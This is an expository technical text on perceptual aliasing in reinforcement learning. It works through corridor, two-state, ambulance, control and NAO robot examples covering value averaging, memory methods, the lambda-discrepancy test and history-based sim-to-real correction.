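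The robot's task was to pick up a green block from a pile. If neither marker points to the green block, a pile with one block on top of the green one can look the same as a pile with three. A single pile can also produce different inputs, depending on where the markers are. The map φ therefore has two arguments here, the real state and the positions of the markers, and the robot can change those positions by looking elsewhere.

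### The eight-state corridor

Whitehead and Ballard used a simpler problem to show what aliasing does to learning. A corridor has seven places, numbered 0 to 6, followed by a goal. The agent can move left or right. It receives a reward of 5000 when it enters the goal and nothing anywhere else. Each place has its own internal state except 2 and 5, which look the same and share a state, M.

Moving right is the best action everywhere, including places 2 and 5, which both look like M. Merging them can still cause problems, because the agent has to work out its policy from estimated values and the two places have different values. The test applied to the pedestrian crossing, where the car should stop with or without an ambulance, would miss this because it compares only the best actions.

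A place d steps from the goal has a true value of 5000 × γ^(d−1). With a discount factor γ of 0.9, place 5 is worth 4500 and place 2 about 3281. Suppose the agent always starts at 0 and moves right, so that it visits 2 and 5 equally often. One-step Q-learning moves each estimate towards the reward received plus 0.9 times the estimate for the next state. The value of state 6 settles at 5000, and the others must satisfy:

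V(4) = 0.9 V(M)

V(3) = 0.9 V(4) = 0.81 V(M)

V(M) = ½ × 0.9 V(3) + ½ × 0.9 × 5000

The last equation has two halves because moving right from M leads to 3 half the time and to 6 the other half. Substituting the second equation into the third gives V(M) = 0.3645 V(M) + 2250, so V(M) = 2250 / 0.6355, or about 3540.

| Place | True value | Learned value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2657 | 2868 |
| 1 | 2952 | 3186 |
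| 2 (looks like M) | 3281 | 3540 |
| 3 | 3645 | 2868 |
| 4 | 4050 | 3186 |
| 5 (looks like M) | 4500 | 3540 |
| 6 | 5000 | 5000 |

The true values rise all the way to the goal, but the learned values have a false peak at place 2. In state 3, the agent compares 0.9 × 3540 = 3186 for moving left with 0.9 × 3186 = 2868 for moving right, and turns back. Moving left always leads to place 2, five steps from the goal, but the estimate for M also includes rewards that followed visits to place 5. Whitehead and Ballard used a discount factor of 0.8 in their plots and found the same false peak.

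The agent makes the bad decision in state 3, which it can identify, but the blind spot there is caused by merging elsewhere in the corridor. Merging situations that require the same action can therefore still cause errors for an agent that learns in this way. Whitehead and Ballard call an internal state consistent only if one action is best in every real state it represents and has the same optimal Q-value in each. M meets the first condition but not the second.

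The error also depends on the learning rule. One-step learning uses the estimated value of the next state in place of the rewards that follow, so a distorted value for M spreads to states 3 and 4. An agent that waited until the end of each trial and averaged the discounted rewards it received would not turn back. It would value moving right from state 3 at 3645 and moving left at 2952, because after moving left it would have to walk the same stretch again.

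### Why the best policy is unstable

Whitehead and Ballard started their agent with the best policy and had it follow that policy 99 per cent of the time while it estimated the values. The false peak appeared, and when they then let the agent revise its policy, the agent moved away from the best one.

Turning back also keeps the agent shuttling between places 2 and 3. It rarely reaches 5, so nearly every move to the right from M leads to 3, and the estimate for M falls. Suppose that the step size α is 0.1, the estimates start at the values above, and only the choice in state 3 can change. The agent turns back 15 times before its estimate for moving left drops below its estimate for moving right. It then continues through place 5 to the goal, which raises the estimate for M again, and after a few more trials the estimate for moving left is once more the higher of the two. Whitehead and Ballard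 found that the system oscillates between policies in this way and never finds a stable one.

In the corridor, the same action in the same state sometimes leads to 3 and sometimes to 6, and the returns differ accordingly. A learner can use this inconsistency to detect that two places have been merged. The car trained without ambulances shows no such inconsistency in its simulator, where its values settle and its predictions are correct.

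### Looking again from another angle

Whitehead and Ballard dealt with aliasing in the block task by having the robot look at each scene several times. After every physical action, the robot makes four perceptual actions, which move the attention marker, and so collects up to five internal states for the same scene. It then chooses the physical action with the highest Q-value in any of these states. They call the chosen state-action pair the "lion" because it takes the lion's share of the credit or blame for what happens next.

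After the action, the robot compares the lion's Q-value with the reward plus the discounted value of the new scene. If the Q-value was too high, the robot resets it to zero. Otherwise it makes an ordinary Q-learning update. The Q-values of the other views change only slowly, so that a view whose value was reset cannot easily regain a high one.

The method works because some views are consistent and others are not. A view centred on a blue block looks the same whether the pile is nearly solved or needs a lot of unstacking. Its value is an average over these cases, so it eventually turns out to be too high for one of them, and the robot resets it. A view centred on the green block includes the number of blocks above it, so the same outcome follows every time. The robot keeps this view's value and learns to direct its attention to the green block.

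In the corridor, the agent at place 2 would expect 3540 from moving right but reach a state worth 0.9 × 2868 = 2581, so it would reset the value of M to zero. That would not solve the problem, because the agent has only one view of each place and nothing to replace M with. The remedy works only if every real state has at least one consistent view.

The block-moving robot had such views, and it learned well. In each run, Whitehead and Ballard gave it 1000 piles of four blocks with exactly one green block, and the robot gave up on a pile after 30 moves. By the end it failed on fewer than 5 per cent of the piles. Averaged over 200 runs, it needed just under 12 moves per pile, about 25 per cent more than the optimum, partly because it chose one action in ten at random. Still, in the hardest states the lion's value was too high about 45 per cent of the time, even after 1000 trials. Whitehead and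 Ballard attribute much of this to chain reactions, in which resetting one value makes the values of earlier states too high as well.

The same sensitivity restricts the method to deterministic tasks, where an action in a given real state always has the same result. If outcomes vary by chance, the robot will sometimes overestimate how well an action will turn out, even with a perfect description of the world, and will then discard that description. Whitehead and Ballard warned that one accident, such as a stack tipping over, could destroy an otherwise perfect policy. They suggested tolerating small or occasional overestimates but had not tested this.

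They had first tried a gentler method that John Grefenstette had used in a missile-evasion task. It subtracts the variance of a decision's returns from their average, so that inconsistent decisions look less attractive. It performed poorly on the blocks, partly because the robot did not meet the merged situations equally often, especially once its policy began to settle. Even a badly inconsistent decision can then have returns that vary little. The corridor agent has the same problem while it shuttles between 2 and 3. It sees M almost only at place 2, so M looks more consistent than it is. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on the training weights, which change with the agent's behaviour.

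### Using memory to separate the situations

Looking again doesn't help when no available view contains the missing information. Whitehead and Ballard mention a bus driver who hears the bell and has to remember it until the next stop. *Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing* (Chrisman, 1992) describes a robot that can see only what is in front of it. Whether it should back up depends on whether a battery charger is behind it, but the view ahead is the same in both cases.

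A robot that drove past the charger a moment ago could remember that it is there. Chrisman therefore added a predictive model that keeps track of things out of sight. The agent learns this model from experience and has to discover which distinctions the model needs. The model uses probabilities, so unlike the lion method, it can handle chance outcomes and noisy perception. Chrisman tested it in a simple simulated environment.

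The agent can discover from its own records that M stands for two different places in the corridor. Suppose it has moved right from M 100 times, reaching 3 on 50 occasions and 6 on the other 50. These counts alone could mean that the corridor is partly random. The agent then sorts them by the state that preceded M. All 50 arrivals from state 1 led to 3, and all 50 from state 4 led to 6. If the outcome were random, it would not depend on the previous state in this way. The agent can therefore split M into two internal states, "M after 1" and "M after 4". Their values settle at 3281 and 4500, the false peak disappears, and the agent in state 3 moves right.

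Chrisman's method splits a state whenever doing so helps the agent predict what it will observe, so the agent may learn far more than its task requires. A delivery robot using this method might devote memory to predicting a blinking light in the hallway, even if the light has nothing to do with its deliveries. *Overcoming Incomplete Perception with Utile Distinction Memory* (McCallum, 1993) proposed splitting a state only when this helps the agent predict utility, meaning its future reward, so that the agent creates only as much memory as the task requires. Such an agent would still split M, because the two halves have very different values, but it would ignore the light.

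Both methods need records in which each of the merged situations occurs many times, along with some earlier event that distinguishes them. If ambulances appeared at random in training and nothing the agent had observed predicted their arrival, sorting the records by history would reveal no pattern. The agent would see only that continuing to drive occasionally leads to a very large penalty.

### Comparing two estimates of the same value

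Modern agents often use a neural network with memory instead of splitting states explicitly, but someone still has to check whether the agent's description is missing anything. The test by Allen and colleagues compares the two kinds of estimate that differed in the corridor. These come from the two ends of TD(λ), a standard family of methods that ranges from one-step learning at λ = 0 to averaging complete returns at λ = 1. The λ-discrepancy is the difference between the estimates at two settings of λ, averaged over the observations and actions the agent encounters.

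When the agent always moves right, one-step learning gives a value of 3540 for M, the internal state that places 2 and 5 share. Averaging complete returns gives about 3890, the mean of 3281 and 4500. The gap of 350 shows that M and the other internal states do not form an MDP. If places 2 and 5 had separate states, the two methods would give the same value for every state.

The gap between the estimates is largest in state 4, where they are 3186 and 4050, although state 4 corresponds to only one real place. An engineer who used the largest gap to find where places had been merged would therefore examine the wrong part of the corridor.

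Allen and colleagues proved that if the two estimates differ under any one policy, they differ under almost all policies, so an engineer doesn't have to find a special policy for the test. In exceptional cases, the estimates agree under every policy. In one example, the agent sees two colours in succession and then must choose up or down. The right choice depends on whether the colours belong to the same family. The cases are balanced so that every observation has an average return of zero, and the estimates therefore agree even though the agent needs to remember the colours. Adding a single bit of memory with random settings nearly always makes the estimates differ.

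Another exception, more important for the ambulance, occurs when the merged states always appear in a fixed proportion, whatever happened before. The researchers show that the problem is then equivalent to an MDP with random outcomes. Suppose one large vehicle in ten in a simulator is an ambulance, with nothing to indicate which, and each encounter ends after one action. With a penalty of 100 for blocking an ambulance, both methods value continuing at −10, so the discrepancy is zero. A driver who could see the ambulance would do much better, but the agent can't tell the penalties from bad luck. The test detects only missing information that the agent could in principle recover from its past, not every hidden variable.

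The agent can compute both estimates from its own observations, actions and rewards, but the proofs apply to estimates that have converged. Early in training, a difference between the two may only mean that one is converging more slowly. Both of the merged situations must also occur in the data, which doesn't happen in a simulator without ambulances.

Allen and colleagues also used the discrepancy to improve the agent's memory. They had a network with memory produce two value estimates and penalised any difference between them, which pushes the memory to store whatever makes the two agree. The agent did better than one with memory but no penalty on all four tasks they tried, including Battleship and a version of Pac-Man with short-range sensors. In the largest version of a task where a robot must find valuable rocks, agents without the penalty learned to leave immediately for a reward of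 10 and never improved on that.

Success on such tasks may not carry over to other kinds of aliasing. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) points out that researchers test most methods for partial observability only on simple cases, such as deleted features or added noise. Real environments also contain opponents with unknown intentions and objects hidden behind other objects. The paper recommends testing on tasks where better memory is known to raise performance, because otherwise a higher score could have some other cause.

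### Certifying a description

An engineer can't tell from a discrepancy at or near zero how confident to be that a description is good enough. Huang (2026), in *Self-Certification of Representation Adequacy*, treats this as a statistical decision. A representation is adequate if an agent that uses it can do as well as one that uses its full history. This is true when all histories with nonzero probability that share a representation also share a best action. Huang calls a violation of this condition an "action conflict".

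By Huang's criterion, the corridor's representation is adequate, because moving right is best in both places that look like M. Yet the λ-discrepancy flags the representation, and one-step Q-learning fails on it. The criterion concerns whether a good policy exists for the representation, not whether a particular learning method will find that policy and keep to it.

To certify a representation, the agent starts with a finite list of environments it might be in. For each one, it knows what observations and costs every action would produce and whether the representation is adequate there. It doesn't know which environment is real. It takes actions and records everything it observes, but doesn't use the costs as evidence. Eventually it reports "adequate" or "inadequate" with a probability of error no greater than δ.

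Huang shows that, when every pair of environments can be told apart and no observation is ever impossible, the lowest achievable cost for small δ is approximately:

C × log(1/δ)

C is the lowest cost of collecting one unit of evidence against every environment in which the opposite report would be correct. If there is only one such environment, and the only informative action has a cost of 2 and yields 0.1 units of evidence on average, then C is 2 / 0.1 = 20. Reaching an error rate of 1 per cent takes about 4.6 units of evidence, for a total cost of about 92, or 46 uses of the action. Reaching an error rate of 1 in 10,000 takes twice as many.

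Testing cannot certify the representation if two environments call for opposite reports but every action produces the same observations in both. The list of possible environments must also be correct. A car could test whether it is in a town with ambulances only if someone had put such a town on the list and specified what the car would observe there.

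## What learning converges to when two states are merged

Two places in the corridor looked like M, and the learned values depended on how often the agent visited each one. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) generalizes this in a theorem that gives the values Q-learning settles on when several real states share one description.

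### The averaging theorem

Suppose that an agent explores with a fixed policy that gives every action some chance in every state. Write z for a merged state, s for a real state and a for an action. With suitably shrinking step sizes, Q-learning converges to values that satisfy this equation for every z and a:

Q(z, a) = Σ_s P(s | z) [ R(s, a) + γ Σ_z′ P(z′ | s, a) max Q(z′, a′) ]

The bracket is the value of action a in one real state s. R(s, a) is the immediate reward. P(z′ | s, a) is the probability that the agent is in merged state z′ next, and the maximum works as in ordinary Q-learning. P(s | z) is the training weight, the share of visits to z in which the real state is s. It doesn't depend on a, because the agent picks its action without knowing s. The outer sum averages the brackets with these weights, so a real state that makes up 90 per cent of the visits has nine times the influence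 of one that makes up 10 per cent.

Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, state a more general version that also covers agents with memory, as long as the rule for updating the memory is fixed in advance. In their version, the learned values are the exact solution of an imaginary MDP whose states are the merged states and whose rewards and transition probabilities are weighted averages of the real ones. In the corridor example, this MDP has a state M from which moving right leads to 3 or 6 on a coin toss. An agent in state 3 of this MDP would be right to turn back, because M is one step behind it and two steps ahead, and each visit to M brings another toss. In the real corridor, moving right from the state just behind 3 always leads back to 3, so the agent goes back and forth.

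The same averaging happens when an engineer divides a continuous quantity into bins. Sinha and Mahajan point out that Q-learning on binned states is equivalent to Q-learning in a POMDP where the agent observes only the bin number.

In an ordinary MDP, Q-learning converges to the same values however the agent explores, provided it keeps trying every action in every state. When states are merged, the final values depend on how the agent explores, because exploration determines how much weight each merged state gets. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2024), in *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs*, measured the effect on a small problem with six states, two observations and two actions. The best policy that always takes the same action on the same observation is worth 2.633. Q-learning found this policy when the agent explored by taking the first action with probability 0.8 on one observation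 and 0.2 on the other. It learned a policy worth 1.064 when the agent chose evenly between the actions, and one worth 0 when the 0.8 and 0.2 were swapped. More data would not have helped in these two cases, since the values had already settled near their theoretical limits.

The proofs require the exploring policy to stay fixed. Most practical agents explore around their current best guess, so the weights change during learning. The values may then keep shifting, as they did for Whitehead and Ballard's agent. Sinha and colleagues leave that case to future work.

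### Two states and one description

Singh and colleagues use a very small example to show how much harm merging states can do. The example has two actions and two real states, 1a and 1b, which look identical to the agent.

| Real state | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | −1, stay in 1a | +1, move to 1b |
| 1b | +1, move to 1a | −1, stay in 1b |

An agent that could tell the states apart would choose B in 1a and A in 1b, and earn 1 at every step. With γ = 0.9, its total discounted reward would be 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10.

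An agent that can't tell 1a from 1b and always takes the same action soon loses on every step. If it always chooses A and starts in 1b, it earns 1 on the first step, moves to 1a, and then loses 1 on every later step, for a total of 1 − 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 1 − 9 = −8. If it starts in 1a, it loses 1 on every step, for a total of −10. Always choosing B gives the same results with the states reversed, so no fixed action can earn more than −8. An agent that tosses a coin at every step is equally likely to gain or lose 1 each time, so its expected total is 0.

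For rewards of R and −R, the loss from the merger is 2γR / (1 − γ), which is 18 when R is 1 and γ is 0.9. Singh and colleagues conclude that confusing just two states can cause an arbitrarily large loss, because R has no upper limit. Part of this is a matter of units, since multiplying every reward by ten also multiplies the best possible total by ten. The loss is more informative when compared with the range of possible totals, which here runs from −10 to 10. The best policy earns 10 with full sight, but after the merger the best fixed choice earns −8. With γ = 0.99, these totals become 100 and −98. Researchers had hoped that performance would decline gradually as descriptions became less complete, and the example shows that this is not true in general. It is weak evidence about the typical case, because its designers gave the two states exactly opposite right answers and made every mistake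 repeat itself.

The theorem shows what Q-learning would do here. Suppose that the agent explores by choosing A 60 per cent of the time. Action A always leaves it in 1a and B always leaves it in 1b, so it spends 60 per cent of its time in 1a. The average immediate reward is 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 1 = −0.2 for A and 0.2 for B. Both actions lead back to the same merged state, and the equation gives:

Q(B) = 0.2 + 0.9 Q(B) = 2

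Q(A) = −0.2 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.6

The agent therefore learns to choose B and expects a total of 2, but it receives −8 at best when it acts on this. B looked good because exploration had kept the agent mostly in 1a, where B is right. Once the agent always chooses B, it spends nearly all its time in 1b, where B is wrong. If exploration had favored B, the agent would have learned to choose A and made the same mistake in reverse.

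An agent can solve this problem by remembering only its last action, which reveals the current state. If it alternates between A and B, it loses at most the first step and earns at least −1 + 9 = 8. It could also choose by step number alone, taking A on odd steps and B on even ones. Sinha and colleagues built a version of Q-learning on this idea, which keeps a separate set of values for each position in a repeating cycle. On their six-state problem, the best policy with a two-step cycle is worth 6.793, compared with 2.633 for the best policy without one. However, their algorithm found it with only one of the three exploring policies they tried. With the other two, it learned policies worth 1.064 and 0.532.

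### How many ambulances the simulator needs

The ambulance encounter is simpler because it ends after one action, so nothing follows the immediate reward and the theorem reduces to a plain average. With the earlier penalties, continuing costs 100 if there is an ambulance and nothing otherwise, and pulling over always costs 1. If ambulances make up a share w of the training visits to the merged state, then:

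Q(continue) = −100w

Q(pull over) = −1

The two values are equal when w is 1 per cent.

| Ambulances in training | Value of continuing | Value of pulling over | Learned action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −1 | continue |
| 0.1% | −0.1 | −1 | continue |
| 0.9% | −0.9 | −1 | continue |
| 1.1% | −1.1 | −1 | pull over |
| 10% | −10 | −1 | pull over |

Below 1 per cent, the car blocks every ambulance it meets. Above 1 per cent, it pulls over for every large vehicle, even on a clear road. A slight change around the threshold replaces one error with the other. More training reduces neither error, although it would reduce errors caused by a small sample.

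Suppose that on real roads one large vehicle in a thousand is an ambulance. If an engineer adds ambulances to the simulator at that rate but gives the agent no feature that identifies them, the value of continuing falls from 0 to −0.1. The agent still continues, blocking every ambulance, because continuing is the best single action, as it was on the country lane. Over a thousand encounters, the agent loses 100 in reward by always continuing and would lose 1000 by always pulling over.

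Engineers often make rare events more common in a simulator so that the agent gets enough practice. If this engineer raises the share of ambulances to 5 per cent, the agent learns to pull over every time, and its total penalty on the real road becomes ten times higher, because the averages it learns are correct for a world with fifty times as many ambulances as the real one. If the agent also had a feature that identified ambulances, it would pull over once in the thousand encounters, for a total penalty of 1. It would then learn the same right action whether the share of ambulances in training was 0.1 or 5 per cent, though the share would affect how soon it did so.

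Changing the penalties, like changing the share, can change which of the two situations the agent handles badly. If the engineer sets the penalty for blocking an ambulance at 2000, the threshold falls to 0.05 per cent, and an agent trained at the true rate pulls over for everything. On the motorway, where the penalty for an unnecessary stop is 50, the threshold is 50 per cent.

### Why tossing a coin helps in one case and not the other

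In the two-state example, choosing at random raises the total from −8 to 0. In the ambulance example, it can't improve on the better of the two fixed actions. If the car pulls over with probability q and ambulances occur at the true rate of 0.1 per cent, the average cost is:

q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0.1

The average cost is linear in q, so it is lowest at one end, where the car never pulls over. A car that pulled over half the time would have an average cost of 0.55, between those of the two fixed policies.

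In the two-state example, the agent earns 1 when its action differs from its last one and loses 1 when it repeats the same action. If it chooses A with probability p, it changes action on a share 2p(1 − p) of steps, so its average reward per step is −(1 − 2p)². This is −1 when p is 0 or 1, −0.64 when p is 0.9, and 0 when p is 0.5.

*Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay, 2015) traces this difference to whether the policy affects how often each hidden state occurs. If those frequencies are fixed, the average reward is linear in the agent's choice probabilities, so some fixed action is at least as good as any mixture. They are fixed for the car, whose decision doesn't affect how many of the vehicles behind it are ambulances, but not in the two-state example, where always choosing A keeps the agent in the one state where A fails.

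That would change if the encounter lasted longer. For example, a blocked ambulance might stay behind the car, with a penalty of 100 per step, until the car pulls over. On each step with a clear road, an ambulance has a 0.1 per cent chance of arriving. A car that never pulls over eventually has an ambulance behind it permanently, and one that pulls over on every step incurs a penalty of 1 per step. If the car pulls over at random on about a third of its steps, no ambulance waits long, and the average penalty falls to about 0.53 per step. The car still cannot tell whether an ambulance is behind it, but its actions now affect how often that happens.

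Montúfar and colleagues show that the best memoryless policies always include one with limited randomness. The limit depends on the number of ambiguous observations and actions, not on the rewards. They also describe a problem in which two hidden states look the same. Each of two actions brings a large reward in one state and a large penalty in the other. A third action brings a moderate penalty in both and leads to a state where every action is rewarded. An agent that can't tell the hidden states apart may do best to take the third action, which an agent that could tell them apart would never take.

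Standard Q-learning can't learn any of these mixtures, because it ends up always taking the action with the highest value. A common modification, called regularisation, gives the agent a bonus for staying unpredictable, so that it favours the better action without always taking it. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2025), in *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs*, proved that this version also converges to values averaged over the merged states. In the two-state example, with the explorer that chose A 60 per cent of the time and a bonus as strong as the one in their experiments, the agent would learn to choose B about 60 per cent of the time and lose about 0.04 per step instead of nearly 1. With the same bonus in the ambulance example, a car trained at the true rate would pull over in about 29 per cent of encounters, raising its average penalty from 0.1 to 0.36. Sinha,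 Geist and Mahajan acknowledge that they can't guarantee the best available policy, and that the result still depends heavily on how the agent explores.

### A good policy that learning doesn't keep

A car trained with ambulances at the true rate learns the best single action its description allows, and its remaining errors come from the missing feature. In longer tasks, the learner may also fail to find the best policy its description allows. *Learning Policies with External Memory* cites a proof by Littman that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, so no known method finds it quickly in every case. It also notes that Q-learning often does badly in partially observable tasks where methods that look further ahead do well.

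Gözel (2026), in *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability*, measured the two sources of loss separately in a control problem simple enough to solve exactly. The agent tries to keep a quantity v at zero by pushing on it, while a hidden force also pushes on v. The hidden force varies randomly but stays similar for about one unit of time. The agent reads v and adjusts its push 20 times per unit of time, and its penalty at any moment is the square of v plus the square of its push. Situations with the same v but different hidden forces are aliased, although they require different pushes.

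A memoryless agent can only push back in proportion to v. The constant of proportionality is the gain, so an agent with a high gain reacts strongly to a small deviation.

| Controller | Gain | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible, using all past readings | – | 0.1989 |
| Best memoryless policy | 1.649 | 0.2196 |
| Resting point of one-step learning | 24.79 | 0.2964 |

The best memoryless policy has a cost 10.4 per cent higher than that of the best possible controller, so the missing information alone does limited harm. Learning settles where the average update to the gain is zero, and the cost there is 35 per cent higher than that of the best memoryless policy. Learning therefore accounts for almost four fifths of the gap between the best possible controller's cost, 0.1989, and the learner's, 0.2964.

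Gözel's learner has a critic, which estimates the cost of being at each value of v, and an actor, which uses those estimates to adjust the gain. The critic can represent the true costs exactly, because they are proportional to v² plus a constant. Its error comes from what it observes. While the agent's push moves v back towards zero, the hidden force on average undoes almost all of that movement, so v seems to stay roughly where it is from one reading to the next. The critic has no term for a hidden force, so it treats this persistence as a property of v itself, and its estimates imply that any deviation will last for a very long time. At the best memoryless policy, it estimates the slope of cost against v² as 16.7, when the true slope is 1.11.

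An actor that relies on these estimates reacts far too strongly. It keeps raising the gain until the penalty for pushing balances the exaggerated penalty for a deviation, which happens at 15 times the best gain. There, the agent holds v almost perfectly still, and nearly all its penalty comes from cancelling the hidden force. Gözel also started six simulated learners at the best memoryless policy. All six moved away from it, as Whitehead and Ballard's agent had in the corridor, and after 1.2 million steps their gain had nearly tripled, to about 4.8.

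### Looking further ahead

The critic errs because it judges persistence over a single step of 0.05 time units. Over several time units, the hidden force changes direction and the deviation does shrink. A learner can account for this if it adds up the actual costs over a longer period before relying on its own estimate. The parameter λ controls the length of that period, as it did in the test by Allen and colleagues.

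| λ | Average steps before using the estimate | Cost at the resting point | Excess over best memoryless policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.2964 | 35% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.2921 | 33% |
| 0.984 | 54 | 0.2699 | 23% |
| 0.99 | 80 | 0.2229 | 1.5% |
| 0.999 | 286 | 0.2198 | 0.1% |

Looking ten steps ahead instead of one makes almost no difference, and most of the improvement comes between λ = 0.98 and λ = 0.99. The hidden force keeps a similar value for about 20 steps, and the excess cost has halved by the time the learner looks nearly three times that far ahead. Gözel found similar ratios, between about 2 and 3.5, when varying the speed of the hidden force and the time between readings. No value of λ is therefore safe for every task. At λ = 0.97, the excess is 29.6 per cent with the original hidden force and 3.9 per cent with one that changes twice as fast. To choose λ, an engineer would need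 to know roughly how long the hidden variable persists, which is hard when nobody has thought to model it.

Giving the critic the hidden force during training also removes the bias, even if the actor still sees only v. A simulator can supply it if it contains the hidden variable. Neither remedy would help the car in the one-step ambulance problem, where the learned values are already the correct averages and there are no later steps to look ahead to.

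A series of readings shows which way the hidden force is pushing, so Gözel tested whether memory would help. The test used neural networks trained with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, for 10 million steps, with five runs in each condition. Some agents received only the current reading and others received the last 32. At λ = 0.9, the median cost was 0.3175 without the extra readings and 0.3165 with them. At λ = 0.99, it was 0.2338 without them and 0.2265 with them. Looking further ahead lowered the cost much more than the extra readings did. The extra readings contained enough information to beat the best memoryless policy, but no run did so, and the networks apparently made little use of them. Allen and colleagues had also found that memory worked better once they added their penalty.

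Gözel had also predicted that agents would keep a good policy at λ = 0.9 if their exploration did not fade during training. None of the five runs with constant exploration kept one.

The finding on memory is the least secure of these results. In Gözel's earlier program, agents given a series of past readings did reach the best memoryless cost at λ = 0.9, with shorter training. The two programs differ in several settings, and Gözel hasn't identified which one matters. The experiments also didn't include recurrent networks, which carry information forward from step to step and are a more common way to give an agent memory.

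The exact results describe the average direction of learning, and Gözel does not prove that an actual learner settles at the resting point. The six learners that started from the best policy lagged about 20 per cent behind the predicted path. At λ = 0.9, the neural networks finished with costs above the predicted value, and in some runs with constant exploration the gain rose and then collapsed to almost zero, which the theory does not explain. The problem has one observed quantity, one hidden force and a simple cost, so the figures of 10.4 and 35 per cent apply to that problem at its default settings. The proportions are reversed in Singh and colleagues' two-state example, where the missing information accounts for a loss of 18 points and the fixed action that Q-learning settles on is as good as any other fixed action, apart from the luck of the starting state.

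## Walking robots trained as moving points

Gözel's agent faced one hidden force. A simulator that treats a walking robot as a point sliding across the floor leaves dozens of quantities hidden. Deng and colleagues trained policies in simulators like this and ran them on a NAO, a small two-legged humanoid robot, to test whether a record of the robot's recent movements could make up for the missing detail.

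### Two postures with the same four numbers

The simulator describes the robot by its position and velocity on the floor:

[x, y, v_x, v_y]

The real NAO's state has 30 numbers, including the positions of its joints. Suppose one NAO has been walking straight and is stable. Another passes through the same spot at the same velocity but has just changed direction sharply and is about to lose its balance. The map φ gives both robots the same four numbers. The first can carry on, while the second needs to steady itself, but a policy that receives only those numbers must give both the same command.

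A point can't lose its balance, so a sharp turn does no harm in the simulator. "Unsteady" therefore has zero training weight, as it did for the ambulance. When Deng and colleagues gave the same velocity commands to the simulated point and the real NAO, the point followed them exactly but the NAO strayed from the path.

The four numbers form a Markov state for the point but not for the real robot, whose next movement also depends on whether it turned sharply a moment ago. As in the corridor, earlier steps can provide this missing information.

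### Why a one-step correction fails

Engineers often improve a simulator by recording the real robot and adjusting the simulator's predictions to match. If the simulator only has a wrong parameter, such as the robot's weight, a correction based on the current state and action may be enough. Deng and colleagues argue that such a correction has no well-defined target once real states with different dynamics have merged into one.

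Suppose, for illustration, that a steady NAO moves 10 centimetres on a forward command, an unsteady one moves 4, and the records contain equal numbers of each. If the correction cannot distinguish the two, the prediction with the smallest squared error is 7 centimetres, which is wrong for both. Over five steps, a robot that stays steady moves 50 centimetres and one that stays unsteady moves 20, but the corrected simulator predicts 35 in either case.

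Adding random variation doesn't solve this. A simulator that chose between 10 and 4 centimetres at random would have the right average and spread for a single step. Over five steps, the real robot's total is always either 50 or 20 centimetres, but the simulator would produce one of those totals in only one run in 16, because it would usually mix long and short steps.

The correction, like merged Q-values, depends on how often each situation occurs in the records. If the robot was unsteady in only 10 per cent of them, the predicted step would be 9.4 centimetres, which would be too long on average for a new policy that turned more sharply. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar point about merged states in general, which lead to a range of possible simplified MDPs with no obvious choice among them.

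The corrected simulator predicts the same step after a sharp turn as after a straight walk, so a policy trained in it cannot learn that sharp turns cause problems.

### Training a summary of the past

Deng and colleagues' method, ASTRA, bases its correction on the robot's history. The researchers first record the real robot. For each recorded step, they place the simulated point in the corresponding state, give it the same command, and store its next state alongside the real robot's.

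A recurrent network then reads the sequence of simulator states and commands and compresses it into a summary, z. The researchers train the network on three predictions, each of which uses z and the current command:

1. It predicts the reward in the real task, so z has to retain information that affects success.
2. It predicts the next value of z, in the form of a normal distribution. If this prediction is good without any earlier history, z is approximately Markov even though the four numbers are not.
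3. It takes the simulator's proposed next state and corrects it to match what the real robot did.

Training minimises a weighted sum of the three errors. A summary that can predict the reward and its own next value is called an approximate information state.

The policy then trains in the corrected simulator with z as its input. At each step, the policy chooses a command, the simulator moves the point, the network corrects the new state, and the corrected state joins the history. In the invented example, recent velocities would show the sharp turn, so the network could predict a step of 4 centimetres. The policy could then learn to slow down when the robot is unsteady and to avoid the turns that make it unsteady.

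When the policy runs on the real robot, a second network produces the summary from the robot's own history. The researchers train this network so that its summaries change the same way the first network's do after the same command.

### Results in the maze and on the pitch

In the navigation task, the NAO had to walk through a physical maze to a goal zone with a 30-centimetre radius, without hitting a wall. In the other task, it had 30 seconds to kick a ball into a goal. Deng and colleagues trained each method with three random seeds and ran 20 trials per seed. The table gives the average success rate and the spread between seeds.

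| Method | How it works | Navigation | Ball-kicking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct transfer | uses the uncorrected simulator | 27% ± 21 | 7% ± 3 |
| Domain randomisation | adds noise to the robot's actions in training | 33% ± 31 | 12% ± 4 |
| IQL | learns from real data without a simulator | 17% ± 14 | 5% ± 3 |
| Direct transfer + IQL | adjusts the simulator-trained policy on real data | 31% ± 10 | 8% ± 1 |
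| RMA | uses history to estimate physical parameters | 51% ± 17 | 10% ± 1 |
| COMPASS | randomises friction, sensor noise and other factors | 50% ± 8 | 40% ± 25 |
| NAS | uses history to correct the next state only | 53% ± 6 | 37% ± 22 |
| ASTRA | uses history and all three predictions | 73% ± 5 | 56% ± 5 |

ASTRA completed the maze in about 44 of 60 trials, compared with 32 for NAS, the next best method. Its lead in ball-kicking is less certain because NAS and COMPASS varied so much between seeds that a single good seed of either could have come close to ASTRA's average.

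The table is better evidence for ASTRA as a whole than for the use of history alone. NAS also bases its corrections on history, yet it did about as well as COMPASS, which randomises the simulator. RMA, which uses history too, almost matched NAS in the maze but was little better than direct transfer at kicking. Deng and colleagues argue that methods of this type are designed for uncertain physical parameters and can't fully make up for missing features.

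Direct transfer averaged 10.9 metres in its successful maze runs, and ASTRA averaged 12.3. The researchers think ASTRA succeeded more often because it took corners less tightly. This can't be the whole explanation, since NAS and COMPASS travelled slightly further than ASTRA but failed more often.

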